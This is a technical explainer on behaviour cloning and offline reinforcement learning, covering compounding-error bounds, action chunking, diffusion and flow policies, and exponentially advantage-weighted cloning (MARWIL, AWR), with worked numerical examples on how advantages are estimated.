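### What the lower bounds cover

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some families of stable systems, a cloned policy's error when acting for H steps is at least a constant multiple of 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrator's own states. For 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. The growth stops at a limit that depends on how sharply the policy can curve.

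This bound applies to *simple* policies, whose average action changes smoothly with the state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. A typical network trained on squared error is one example, with or without Gaussian noise of fixed size. The bound holds for any training algorithm, including cloning, methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations, and offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. A weaker bound covers many smooth policies whose randomness varies with the state. Their error shrinks with more data, but more slowly than the error on the demonstrator's states.

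If the system may be unstable in open loop, the factor becomes 2^H, and no offline method can avoid it, even with a policy that remembers the whole run. The theorem applies only when the state has enough dimensions, about 43 for a 100-step run. In one dimension, the factor can be avoided. Suppose each step multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1, always the same one, and then adds the action. A policy that alternately subtracts and adds 1.1x brings x to zero within two steps, whichever multiplier applies. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a physical example, a plasma in which a clone's errors grow exponentially but training on the states the learner itself reaches keeps the growth polynomial.

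These are worst cases, and they assume the learner doesn't know how the system responds. Someone with a reliable model of the car could rule out every clone that would destabilise it. Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet the clones' shortfall there barely changed with the horizon.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove an upper bound on plain cloning's error when the demonstrator is stable in closed loop, even if the system is unstable in open loop. If the demonstrator's states at each step are spread smoothly over a region, with no direction missing, the clone's error while acting is at most its training error times a factor proportional to H. Such demonstrations include small deviations in every direction, so a smooth clone that fits them also responds correctly to its own small errors.

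In simulations of the hard stable system, the cloned policy's error when controlling the system rose during training, even as its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random actions outperformed every trained policy because the system settles by itself. A low held-out loss is therefore weak evidence that a continuous controller is safe to run.

### Playing several actions before looking again

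Many robot policies use *action chunking*, predicting a block of upcoming actions from one observation and executing all or part of it before the next observation. If the system is stable in open loop, any deviation shrinks while a chunk is executed, because the clone makes no corrections that could amplify it. Suppose the clone's reaction to each new observation multiplies a deviation by 5, and each step without an observation shrinks it by 10%. Sixteen such steps shrink it to 19% of its size, which more than offsets the fivefold increase, so the deviation is smaller at each observation than at the one before.

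Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a general version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). With long enough chunks, the clone's error while acting is at most a constant times its training error, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The clone must also be stable in some model of the system, though not necessarily an accurate one, and must execute each chunk in full. The guarantee does not cover a clone that predicts sixteen actions and executes only one.

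Their experiments fit this account. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task from the same collection as the can and nut tasks, executing longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. The Tool Hang policies output target positions, and a low-level controller steadies the arm. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that the benefit on robot arms can be large. They also tested *delayed* policies, which receive a new observation at every step but choose each action from one several steps old. The last column of the table shows a chunking policy run with a random delay at each step.

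| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 manipulation tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A delayed policy still makes a decision at every step, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking works. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older observation contains less of the clone's accumulated error. For smooth, deterministic systems, they prove that errors can grow by a factor of order 2^H for single-step policies, but by at most (k+1)^(H/k) for chunks or delays of k steps. With H = 100 and k = 10, this upper bound is still about 26 billion, so we can't use the theorem to estimate the size of the benefit.

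Human pauses also make continuous control harder to clone. A person opening a drawer may stop for a moment after gripping the handle, and every frame of the pause looks the same. A clone that sees only the current frame can't tell how long it has waited. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this with scripted demonstrators who attached a leg to a table. With 200 or more demonstrations, playing one action at a time worked best when the demonstrator's actions depended only on the two frames the clone could see. Longer chunks of actions worked better when hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements were added. With only 100 demonstrations, chunks of four actions were best even without the pauses, which suggests that compounding error matters most when data are scarce.

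A longer memory can replace the chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations that included the hidden pauses, clones that saw 12 to 20 frames and played fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-frame clone played six actions at a time and reached 90.6%.

The stability assumption also looks doubtful for many robot tasks. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At most points, the error's later growth or shrinkage was too small or too uncertain to classify. At the remaining points, the error grew more often than it shrank, and observing again after every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Stability probably explains only part of chunking's success on these tasks. Trying several chunk lengths is still worthwhile on a robot arm that follows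 position commands, but executing long chunks is risky on anything that falls over without active control.

### Diffusion policies

A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several steps. It did better than a network trained on squared error on the hard system of Simchowitz and colleagues, and adding chunks improved it further. Its randomness can vary with the state, so it falls outside their definition of a simple policy. They do not prove that diffusion policies avoid exponential growth in general.

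*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared squared-error regression with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 benchmarks. With the same network design, the two did about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies were clearly better only on a few tasks that demand high precision, such as Tool Hang, where they succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 58% for regression.

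The results count against the common explanation that these policies do better because they can represent several ways of doing a task, where regression would average them. Flow policies still led by 72% to 64% when the demonstrator was deterministic, and replacing their random starting numbers with zeros barely changed their success. A much simpler policy that refines its action in two steps nearly matched them, provided training included noise and corrected both steps. Randomness while acting is therefore probably not what helps on these tasks, even if it helps on the hard system.

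### Noise while collecting demonstrations

When the system is unstable in open loop, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during execution but record the intended actions. In driving, for example, the noise pushes the car off course, and the log then records how the driver brings it back. ALVINN's shifted camera images served a similar purpose.

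If half the runs are noisy and half are clean, the error while acting is at most of order H/σ² times the training error on the mixture, where σ is the size of the noise. The proof requires that the demonstrator is stable in closed loop, that the dynamics and policies are smooth, and that the noise is below a certain size. The noise moves the system most in the directions where action errors do the most damage, so the data contain the most examples of recovery in those directions. The noise therefore does not have to reach every possible state.

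Both details of the recipe matter. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic. Using only noisy runs can leave an error that better fitting does not remove, because the noise shifts the average path away from the clean one. With the full recipe, one round of collection did about as well on HalfCheetah as methods that repeatedly return to the demonstrator. But the recipe requires new data, so it cannot be applied to existing driving logs, and in most cases noise cannot be added to a patient's treatment.

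### Turning actions into tokens

Another approach is to make the actions discrete by dividing each control into bins. Many robot policies do this because they use the same kind of network as language models, which predicts one symbol from a finite list. The clone can then match the demonstrator's bin exactly, so it can be trained with log loss. However, it executes the representative action of each bin, which differs slightly from what the demonstrator did.

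Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, bound the combined effect. For a demonstrator whose actions vary, and leaving out constants,

shortfall ≲ H √(log(|Π|/δ) / n) + H² ε_q,

where the first term is the log-loss bound for n runs and |Π| candidate policies, and ε_q is the average rounding error. More data reduces only the first term. If steering runs from −1 to 1 in 200 equal bins, the rounding error is at most 0.005, and the second term allows a loss of up to 50 steps in 100. Cao and Xie also prove that the loss from rounding can be of order Hε_q whatever the learner does, which here is half a step. A variant of their method matches that lower figure by learning a model of the system, simulating a run from the starting state and playing the simulated actions without looking. It relies on an accurate model.

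Cao and Xie's main bound assumes that disturbances to the demonstrator's runs die away, and that a small change in the state changes the clone's action probabilities only slightly. A deterministic driver who turns the wheel a little further for each extra centimetre of drift violates the second assumption, because even a small change in drift moves all the probability from one angle to another. Equal-width action bins can satisfy a looser version of this assumption that ignores changes of a few bin widths, but codes that a network learns from the data may not. Cao and Xie construct a case in which learned codes have a tiny average rounding error on the demonstrator's runs, yet the policy loses a constant fraction of the possible reward, even with unlimited data.

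### Reweighting the same log

Weighted cloning also learns a policy from a fixed log, so these lower bounds apply to it. In the example with two systems, every demonstration near the origin has x = 0. Multiplying the weights of some of those entries by ten does not show how the clone should respond when x is 0.001. Rewards do not distinguish the two systems either, because the demonstrator earns the same reward in both.

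Cloning from a mixed log may work better than in this example, because different drivers stray in different directions, provided the weighting keeps some of those drives. For a continuous controller, it therefore makes sense to consider the form of the policy and the range of states in the log before the weights. Position commands, action chunks and a longer memory can all be combined with weighting, and they address a source of error that no choice of weights can remove.

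## The exponentially weighted objective

Weighted cloning keeps the loss of plain cloning but multiplies each logged decision's term by the exponential of its estimated advantage:

L_β(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ exp(βÂᵢ) log π(aᵢ|sᵢ).

Âᵢ is the estimated advantage of the i-th logged action, and β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how steeply the weight rises with advantage. When β is 0, every weight is 1 and the loss is the plain cloning loss. When β is 0.1, a logged action that steers back from the edge of the road (advantage +6) has a weight of 1.82, and one that holds straight (advantage −14) has a weight of 0.25.

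Wang and colleagues call the method monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning, or MARWIL. The exponential comes from maximizing expected return while keeping the policy close to what the drivers did. Some steps of the derivation are exact, but others substitute the logged states for the states the new policy would visit.

### The gain over the logged drivers

The derivation starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Let J(π) be the expected return of a whole drive under policy π, and let d_π(s) be the average number of times per drive that π reaches state s. Then

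J(π) − J(μ) = Σ_s d_π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a),

where μ is the drivers' policy and A is the advantage under μ.

To prove this, we add up the advantages along a drive. On average, the advantage of an action equals the reward it earns, plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Each intermediate value therefore appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the starting state. Averaged over the new policy's drives, the total reward is J(π) and the starting value is J(μ).

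For example, a policy that steers back from the edge of the road 90% of the time has an average advantage there of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14 = 4. Each visit the new policy makes to that state adds 4 steps of reward to its gain over the drivers, regardless of how often the drivers visited it.

### Replacing the new policy's states with logged ones

A log cannot supply d_π, because nobody has run the new policy. The derivation therefore swaps in the drivers' visits:

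L(π) = Σ_s d_μ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a).

This is the first step where the method assumes there is no distribution shift. Using the drivers' state visits in place of the new policy's is harmless when the new policy is very close to theirs. The drivers' average advantage is zero in every state, so a slightly different policy has an average advantage close to zero and visits states at slightly different rates. The error is the product of these two small differences.

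For larger changes, the error can be serious. Suppose a new policy takes corners faster and ends up on the gravel shoulder in 30% of drives, where its actions have an average advantage of −20. The policy then loses an average of 6 steps per drive on the gravel. If the drivers touched the gravel in one drive out of 1,000, L(π) includes a loss of only 0.02 steps per drive.

### Solving for the improved policy

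To keep L(π) trustworthy, the next step charges the new policy for departing from the drivers. It maximises

L(π) − (1/β) Σ_s d_μ(s) KL(π‖μ),

with the KL divergence taken separately in each state. This divergence is infinite if π ever takes an action that μ never takes, so the solution uses only actions that somebody took. A large β makes departures cheap.

The penalty applies to actions in logged states but does not directly limit how far the states can move. Small departures also add up over a drive, as the figures below show.

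Both terms contain the factor d_μ(s), so we can solve for each state separately. Define

π̃(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(βA(s,a)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(βA(s,a)).

Z(s) makes the probabilities in state s add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective for one state gives

Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) − (1/β) KL(π‖μ) = (1/β) [log Z(s) − KL(π‖π̃)].

Only the last divergence depends on π. It is zero when π equals π̃ and positive otherwise, so π̃ is the best policy. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) start from a fixed limit on the divergence and derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Their β is the reciprocal of the β used here.

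Take a state in which the drivers chose three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expected returns are 1, 2 and 4. The value of the state is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. With β = 1:

| Logged probability | Expected return | Advantage | exp(advantage) | Probability × exp(advantage) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 2 | +0.4 | 1.49 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
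| 0.1 | 4 | +2.4 | 11.02 | 1.10 | 0.59 |

The fifth column adds up to Z(s) = 1.88, and dividing each entry by this sum gives the new probabilities. The expected return rises from 1.6 to about 3.0 if the logged mix of driving resumes after this one decision. The second action loses probability even though its advantage is positive, because an action gains probability only if its advantage exceeds log Z(s)/β, which is 0.63 here.

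The new policy's KL divergence from the drivers in this state is 0.77. If the divergence were that large at each of 100 decisions, it would total 77 over a whole drive. A typical drive by the new policy would then be about 10³³ times as likely under that policy as under the drivers, so a log of 1,000 drives would contain nothing like it.

The right β depends on the scale of the rewards. At the edge of the road, where the two advantages differ by 20, β = 0.07 turns the 70/30 split into about 90/10. With β = 1, the chance of holding straight would fall to about one in a billion.

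### Fitting a network to the improved policy

The formula gives π̃ one state at a time, but a real log rarely visits exactly the same state twice. A neural network π_θ with parameters θ has to generalise from the states that the log does contain. The last step therefore chooses the network that minimises KL(π̃‖π_θ), averaged over logged states. Leaving out a term that does not depend on θ, this means maximising

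Σ_s d_μ(s) (1/Z(s)) Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(βA(s,a)) log π_θ(a|s).

The divergence used here, KL(π̃‖π_θ), runs in the opposite direction from the one in the penalty, so training needs advantages only for logged actions. Using KL(π_θ‖π̃) would require evaluating actions that the network proposes, including some that do not appear in the log.

The formula for π̃ contains μ(a|s), which was not recorded. Its value isn't needed, because actions already appear in the log in proportion to μ. If 700 of 1,000 entries in a state steer back, summing over the entries automatically gives steering back its factor of 0.7. Equivalently, μ(a|s) cancels in the importance weight π̃(a|s)/μ(a|s), leaving exp(βA)/Z(s). It would not cancel for a policy fixed in advance.

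Wang and colleagues then drop the factor 1/Z(s), which leaves the loss at the start of the section. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. For every step of every logged run, add up the rewards from that step to the end, discounting later ones. Call the result Rₜ.
2. Train a network V to predict Rₜ from the state by minimising squared error.
3. Estimate each advantage as Âₜ = (Rₜ − V(sₜ))/c, where c is a running average of the typical size of Rₜ − V(sₜ). Dividing by c makes a given β mean roughly the same thing on different tasks.
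4. Choose β and give each logged entry the weight exp(βÂₜ).
5. Train the policy network to maximise the weighted sum of log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ).

In practice, both networks train together on small random batches. For a policy that outputs a steering angle with Gaussian noise of fixed width, step 5 is weighted least squares. The method also handles an action with a discrete part and a continuous part, because their log probabilities add. The estimate in step 3 is crude, since a single return depends a good deal on chance.

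### The implicit weight on each state

Dropping 1/Z(s) changes how much each state counts in the training objective. In the three-action state, the average weight of a logged entry is 1.88, so the state counts 1.88 times as much as in plain cloning. In effect, training weights each state in proportion to d_μ(s) × Z(s) rather than d_μ(s).

With exact advantages, Z(s) is never below 1. It equals 1 where all logged actions are equally good. Otherwise, it grows with β and with how much the actions differ in quality. In the three-action state, it is 1.14 at β = 0.5 and 13 at β = 2.

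Peng and colleagues drop Z(s) between two lines of their derivation without comment. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies*, justify dropping it by arguing that it does not depend on the network's parameters and so cannot move the optimum. This argument is correct for a network that can match π̃ exactly in every state, because the weight on each state then does not affect the optimum. But Z(s) differs between states, so dropping it matters whenever a network must give up accuracy in one state to gain it in another.

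Suppose the network cannot distinguish the three-action state from an equally common second state, in which the drivers chose with the same probabilities but all three actions are equally good. The improved policy takes the third action 59% of the time in the first state and 10% in the second. The network takes it 34% of the time in both states without the extra weight, which is the average, and 42% with it.

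In this case the extra weight helps, because it favours the state where the choice matters. But it does not depend on how often the new policy will visit either state, and it can also come from chance. Suppose every action in a state is equally good, but chance moves the return up or down by 2. The estimated advantages are then +2 and −2, and with β = 1 the average weight is 3.8. Training then emphasises a state where there is nothing to learn. One could remove the effect by training another network to predict the weight from the state alone, which estimates Z(s), and dividing the weight by that network's output.

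### Improvement with exact advantages

Wang and colleagues prove that π̃ is at least as good as μ from every state, provided that the advantages are exact. For the exponential weight, the equation for one state shows why. Setting π = π̃ and rearranging gives

Σₐ π̃(a|s) A(s,a) = (1/β) [log Z(s) + KL(π̃‖μ)].

Neither term on the right is negative. In the three-action state they are 0.63 and 0.77, which sum to the 1.40 increase in expected return. Kakade and Langford's identity expresses the gain over the drivers, from any starting state, as a sum of average advantages along the new policy's path. If the average advantage is not negative in any state, the sum cannot be negative, whichever states the path visits.

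The proposition is more general than the exponential. It covers any rule of the form

g(π̃(a|s)) = g(μ(a|s)) + h(s, A(s,a)),

where g is an increasing function and h increases with the advantage. The exponential rule takes g to be the logarithm and h to be βA − log Z(s). Weighting each entry by its advantage when that is positive, plus a small constant, also qualifies. The exponential is special only as the best trade between advantage and KL divergence.

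Distribution shift does not affect this result because the result assumes we know π̃ in every state, including states the drivers never reached, where we could not compute it from the log.

### The lower bound for a trained network

A second proposition covers the network π_θ, which only approximates π̃. With a discount factor γ, and J now meaning the expected discounted return,

J(π_θ) − J(μ) ≥ −√2 M √δ₁ / (1 − γ) + δ₂ / ((1 − γ)β) − √2 γ G √δ₂ / (1 − γ)².

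- The first term is the possible loss from imperfect fitting. δ₁ is the KL divergence between π_θ and π̃, in whichever direction is smaller, averaged over the states that π̃ would reach. M is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, under the learned policy.
- The second term is a guaranteed gain. δ₂ is the KL divergence of π̃ from the drivers, averaged over logged states. Since π̃ maximises the penalised objective, and staying with μ would score zero, its gain on the logged states must at least pay for its penalty.
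- The third term is the possible loss from using the drivers' states in place of the new policy's. G is the largest average advantage that π̃ has in any state. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² makes this loss grow with the square of the effective horizon, as in the old bound for plain cloning.

The bound helps show what can go wrong, but it is far too loose to certify a policy. If γ = 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps), every state has the advantages of the three-action example, β = 1, and the fit is perfect, then the second term is +77 and the third is about −17,000. The true gain would be +140, because the new policy gains 1.4 at every step whichever states it visits. If the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in every state, the bound is positive only for β below about 0.005, which gives a policy hardly different from plain cloning.

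The first term is equally loose. If no reward exceeds 1, M can be as large as 100, and a δ₁ of 0.01 then allows a loss of 1,400 steps. We also cannot measure δ₁ from the log, because training measures the fit on logged states, while δ₁ concerns the states that π̃ would reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this substitution and call it a heuristic.

In the published conference reviews of the paper by Wang and colleagues, one reviewer thought this a serious gap. The reviewer points out that the usual analysis of cloning assumes that the data come from the policy being copied, but here that policy is π̃, which produced no data. Another reviewer answered that the mix of states does not change which policy is best in each state, and that it is common to assume that every state will occur many times.

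Both reviewers have a point, but the objection matters more in practice. The reply holds for unlimited data and a network that can represent π̃ everywhere, and neither is available with a log of 1,000 drives. The objection also means that Foster and colleagues' bounds do not apply to weighted cloning, because those bounds compare a clone with whoever produced the runs.

### MARWIL's experiments

The main test was a simulated soccer task in which one player tries to score in an undefended goal. The player observes 59 numbers and chooses to dash, turn or kick, with continuous settings for direction and force. At each step of the training data, the action came with probability ε from a policy that always scores, and otherwise from a random policy. The researchers varied ε from 0.1 to 0.5 and added noise to the continuous settings.

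The researchers compared MARWIL with plain cloning and two policy-gradient baselines. The simpler baseline weights each entry by 1 + βA, which is close to exp(βA) when βA is small. If an action is bad enough, this weight is negative and training lowers the action's probability. An exponential weight is always positive, so it only makes training imitate the action less strongly. The other baseline corrected for the drivers' policy with importance weights, which was possible because the researchers had generated the data and knew every probability. Averaged over three runs, MARWIL scored most often in every setting. The noise hurt the policy-gradient methods more than it hurt cloning.

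Plain cloning also beat the policy that produced the data, even though it used no rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to their network, whose continuous outputs have a small, fixed amount of randomness. Such a network averages the random settings instead of reproducing them. The fair baseline for weighting is therefore plain cloning, since a comparison with the behaviour policy exaggerates what weighting achieved.

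The soccer data also suit the method because they contain many recoveries. Random actions repeatedly put the player in awkward positions, and the perfect policy often then recovers from them. The noisy demonstrations of Zhang and colleagues have the same benefit, but in the soccer data the weights also have to separate the good actions from the random ones.

The second test used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy saw a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chose a steering angle. The reward was the car's speed, and a crash ended the run. The data came from ten matches driven by a simple rule that keeps the car on course, which the researchers treated as optimal, and ten driven at random. The scores are total rewards per run:

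| β | Policy gradient, weight 1 + βA | MARWIL, weight exp(βA) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cloning) | 2,710 | 2,710 |
| 0.25 | 6,396 | 5,583 |
| 0.5 | 6,735 | 6,832 |
| 0.75 | 6,758 | 7,670 |
| 1 | 7,152 | 9,492 |

Using rewards at all made the largest difference. Even the weaker method at β = 0.25 doubled the clone's score. The exponential had an advantage only at β = 0.5 and above, and the advantage was largest at β = 1. A reviewer remarked that the best score came at the highest β tested, so the results don't show where the improvement would stop.

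Each match was either entirely good or entirely random, so separating good data from bad did not require judging individual actions. One could have discarded the ten low-scoring matches and cloned the rest. Without a score for that clone, the TORCS result shows that weighting can cope with a log that is half random play, but not that it works better than filtering.

The third test is the most realistic and the hardest to assess. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on millions of replays, or tens of billions of time steps, of people playing the mobile battle game King of Glory. They report that it reached the level of an experienced human player in a proprietary test of one-against-one play. The main text gives no scores and no comparison with a plain clone, so the result shows that the method works at this scale but not how much the weights contributed. A table in the draft compared the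 two, but a reviewer complained that it did not explain how the listed versions differed.

### Earlier exponential weights

The idea of turning reinforcement learning into weighted regression is older than MARWIL. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, built on 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton, who treated rewards as if they were probabilities. Their algorithm alternates between weighting each sampled action by a transformed reward and refitting the policy to the weighted samples. The transformation is an exponential, and the algorithm adjusts its steepness as it learns. After about two hours of training, a simulated three-joint arm moved almost exactly as the best analytical controller would.

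Peters and Schaal considered only immediate rewards and treated the mix of states as fixed, which is reasonable for one-step tasks such as the website's choice of headline. The later methods applied the same weighted regression to long sequences of decisions, where the mix of states does change.

*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) addresses the shift in the state distribution directly. The method limits the KL divergence between the new policy's joint state-action distribution and that of the data. It also requires the new state distribution to be consistent with the environment's dynamics. The solution again contains an exponential, but the exponent uses a value function chosen to satisfy these constraints.

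In the older method, the new policy's joint distribution is the logged one multiplied by the exponential, so a state gains weight because the new policy would visit it more often. MARWIL uses the drivers' value function, so its state weight loses this meaning. However, the older method has to solve a harder optimisation problem, and it still depends on its starting data. In simulated robot table tennis, it raised the success rate from about 24% to about 39% and then stalled, though it reached 59% with a better starting policy.

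In 2018, Abdolmaleki and colleagues published maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which adapted relative entropy policy search to deep networks. Peng and colleagues describe MPO as learning a critic for the current policy, with training targets that depend partly on the critic's own estimates, and then improving the policy under a KL limit. MARWIL, by contrast, needs only the returns already in the log.

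### Advantage-weighted regression

The algorithm of Peng and colleagues is close to MARWIL when the log is fixed. They designed it mainly for online learning. Each round adds about 2,000 new steps to a store of the latest 50,000, refits a value network to the stored returns, and refits the policy with exponential weights. When the log is fixed, the algorithm uses the log as the store.

Unlike reward-weighted regression, it subtracts a baseline, so each action is weighted by the exponential of its advantage instead of its return. In theory the baseline has no effect within a single state, because it multiplies all the weights there by the same number. But once Z(s) is dropped, the baseline greatly affects how much weight each state gets relative to others. Suppose the value is 80 early in a drive and 8 near the end. With β = 0.1 and no baseline, early entries get about 1,300 times the weight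 of late ones, only because more reward lies ahead. Subtracting the value removes this distortion, although the milder distortion from dropping Z(s) remains.

Peng and colleagues found that removing the baseline clearly hurt performance, as did training only on the latest policy's data. With the baseline and data from earlier policies, the method's final score on the simulated walker was 5,813, against 406 for reward-weighted regression. They also tested the method on fixed logs of one million steps, where it matched or beat the policy that produced the data. Those logs all came from trained demonstrators, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method would perform on a log that includes reckless drivers.

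Peng and colleagues also showed that when many policies produced the data, the correct baseline in a state is the average of the policies' values, weighted by how often each policy reaches that state. A single value network trained on all the returns learns this average, so we don't need to know which policy produced each trajectory.

The numerator of the advantage is harder to estimate. The exact formula needs the average return if every driver took the same action in the same state, which would require returning the car to that state repeatedly. Peng and colleagues instead use the single logged return, which can attribute the effect of a driver's skill to the action that driver chose. Suppose a careful and a reckless driver reach a state equally often and choose between two actions that make no difference. The careful driver takes the first action 90% of the time and earns 50, while the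 reckless driver takes it 10% of the time and earns 30. The average return in this state is 40, but after the first action it is 48, so the action appears to have an advantage of +8 even though it has no effect. Copying it does no damage here, but the new policy will not earn those 8 steps unless it also copies the careful driver's later decisions.

Feng and colleagues later applied the exponential weight to a newer kind of policy, a generative one related to diffusion policies. They multiply its training loss by the weight and treat negative advantages as zero. Actions with negative advantages therefore keep a weight of 1, and the policy improves only by giving more weight to actions with positive advantages. The average score rose from 82.3 for the unweighted clone to 89.0 on nine simulated locomotion tasks, and from 66.3 to 80.6 on six maze tasks.

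## Estimating which logged actions were good

The weight exp(βÂ) uses an estimated advantage Â because the log records the rewards that followed each action on a single drive, not the action's advantage. Those rewards also depend on chance, the driver's later decisions, and sometimes things nobody recorded.

### The observed return minus a fitted value

The simplest estimate is MARWIL's R − V(s), the logged return minus a fitted value. It needs one ordinary regression and no predictions about actions nobody took, but the estimate is noisy because R comes from a single drive.

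Suppose five in six drivers who steer back at the edge of the road stay in the lane for the remaining 60 steps, and one in six leaves it at once. Half of those who hold straight stay in the lane, and the other half leave at once. The expected returns are still 50 and 30, and the value of the state is still 44. But each drive returns either 60 or 0, so the estimated advantage is +16 or −44 whichever action the driver took.

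A longer log does not remove this noise, because training takes the exponential of each estimate before averaging. With β = 0.1, the policy would steer back 95% of the time if trained on exact advantages, but only 80% of the time if trained on single returns, however many drives the log contains.

The estimate also depends on the rest of the drive. If a driver leaves the road for good at step 80, every earlier decision loses 20 steps of return, including a well-judged turn at step 10. In a log of mostly poor driving, good actions therefore look worse than they are, because later mistakes lower their returns. Grigsby and Qi (2021) avoided single-return estimates for this reason in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*.

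This problem is easy to spot in the data because neighbouring entries from the same drive have almost the same estimated advantage, even where the driver's actions differed a lot. The estimates also usually vary most at the start of a drive, when the most driving remains.

### Mixing observed rewards with predicted values

One way to reduce the noise is to stop adding up observed rewards after a while and let the value network predict the rest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the one-step surprise

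δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the reward plus the predicted value of the next state, minus the value predicted a moment earlier. Their estimate adds up the surprises from step t onwards, with less weight on later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the sum is again R − V(s), while with λ = 0, only the first surprise remains. The same mixture applied to returns is called *TD(λ)*, where TD stands for temporal difference.

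Suppose a driver steers back from the edge, which has an advantage of +6, and ten steps later a tyre bursts and lowers the expected return by 20. Without discounting, λ = 1 gives the steering an estimated advantage of −14. With λ = 0.9, the burst's effect is multiplied by about 0.35, so the estimate is about −1. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is almost +6.

In exchange, errors in V affect the comparison between actions. If the value network's estimate for the gravel shoulder is 10 too high, λ = 0 adds 10 to the estimated advantage of any action that leads there. With λ = 1, the estimate uses only one prediction, V(s), and an error in it shifts the estimated advantage of every action in that state equally. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than noise, because more data reduces noise, but a biased method can still settle on a poor solution. They were writing about policy gradients, which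 weight actions by the advantage itself. With an exponential weight, noise also causes errors that more data doesn't remove, so the case for a λ below 1 is stronger.

Peng and colleagues used TD(λ) returns in advantage-weighted regression and found that single returns worked somewhat worse. To check whether V is accurate enough for a low λ, one can group states from held-out drives by predicted value and compare each group's average return with its predicted value. If states with a predicted value of 50 have an average return of 40, a low λ will pass that error on to the weights.

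### A reckless action that succeeds one time in ten

Noise does the most harm when one action's outcome is much more variable than another's. Suppose the reward also includes a bonus for arriving early, and a car is stuck behind a slow lorry. Waiting always returns 40. Overtaking on a blind bend returns 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 10. The drivers wait 90% of the time, so the value of the state is 37. With β = 0.1:

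| | Waiting | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | +3 | −27 |
| Weight from the exact advantage | 1.35 | 0.07 |
| Average weight from single returns | 1.35 | 54.5 |
| New probability, exact advantages | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| New probability, single returns | 18% | 82% |

Each successful overtake has an estimated advantage of +63 and a weight of 545. In 1,000 visits to this state, about ten overtakes succeed, and they account for 82% of the total weight. The new policy's expected return is about 15, compared with 37 for the drivers it was supposed to improve on.

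More generally, if the error in Â is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it multiplies the average weight by exp(β²σ²/2). With β = 0.1, that factor is 1.6 for σ = 10 and 90 for σ = 30. The factor would cancel if the noise were the same for every action in a state, but gambles have more variable outcomes, so the weighting favours them. A low λ doesn't help when the gamble resolves within one step, because the first surprise then includes the luck.

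Averaging before taking the exponential fixes this. Wang and colleagues mention training a second network to predict R − V(s) from the state and action across many drives. For the lorry, this network would predict the average of the 100 overtakes, −27, so each would get a weight of 0.07. Wang and colleagues used the single-drive estimate in their experiments because it was simpler and worked well enough.

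Many standard tests would not have exposed the difference, because the usual simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*. They studied related methods that train a policy to predict the action from the state and the return that followed, then run it with a high return as input. In their gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two others lose on average but sometimes win. The return-conditioned policy averaged −0.02 even at its best setting, and they show that no amount of data would fix this. A method with a learned critic averaged 1.0. Their fix is to group trajectories so that group membership does not depend on luck, then replace each trajectory's return with its group's average. On the puzzle game 2048, this raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 is the maximum.

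One way to check a log for luck is to find the entries with the largest weights, then look up the most similar entries with the same action. If most of those similar entries ended badly, the large weights are due to luck.

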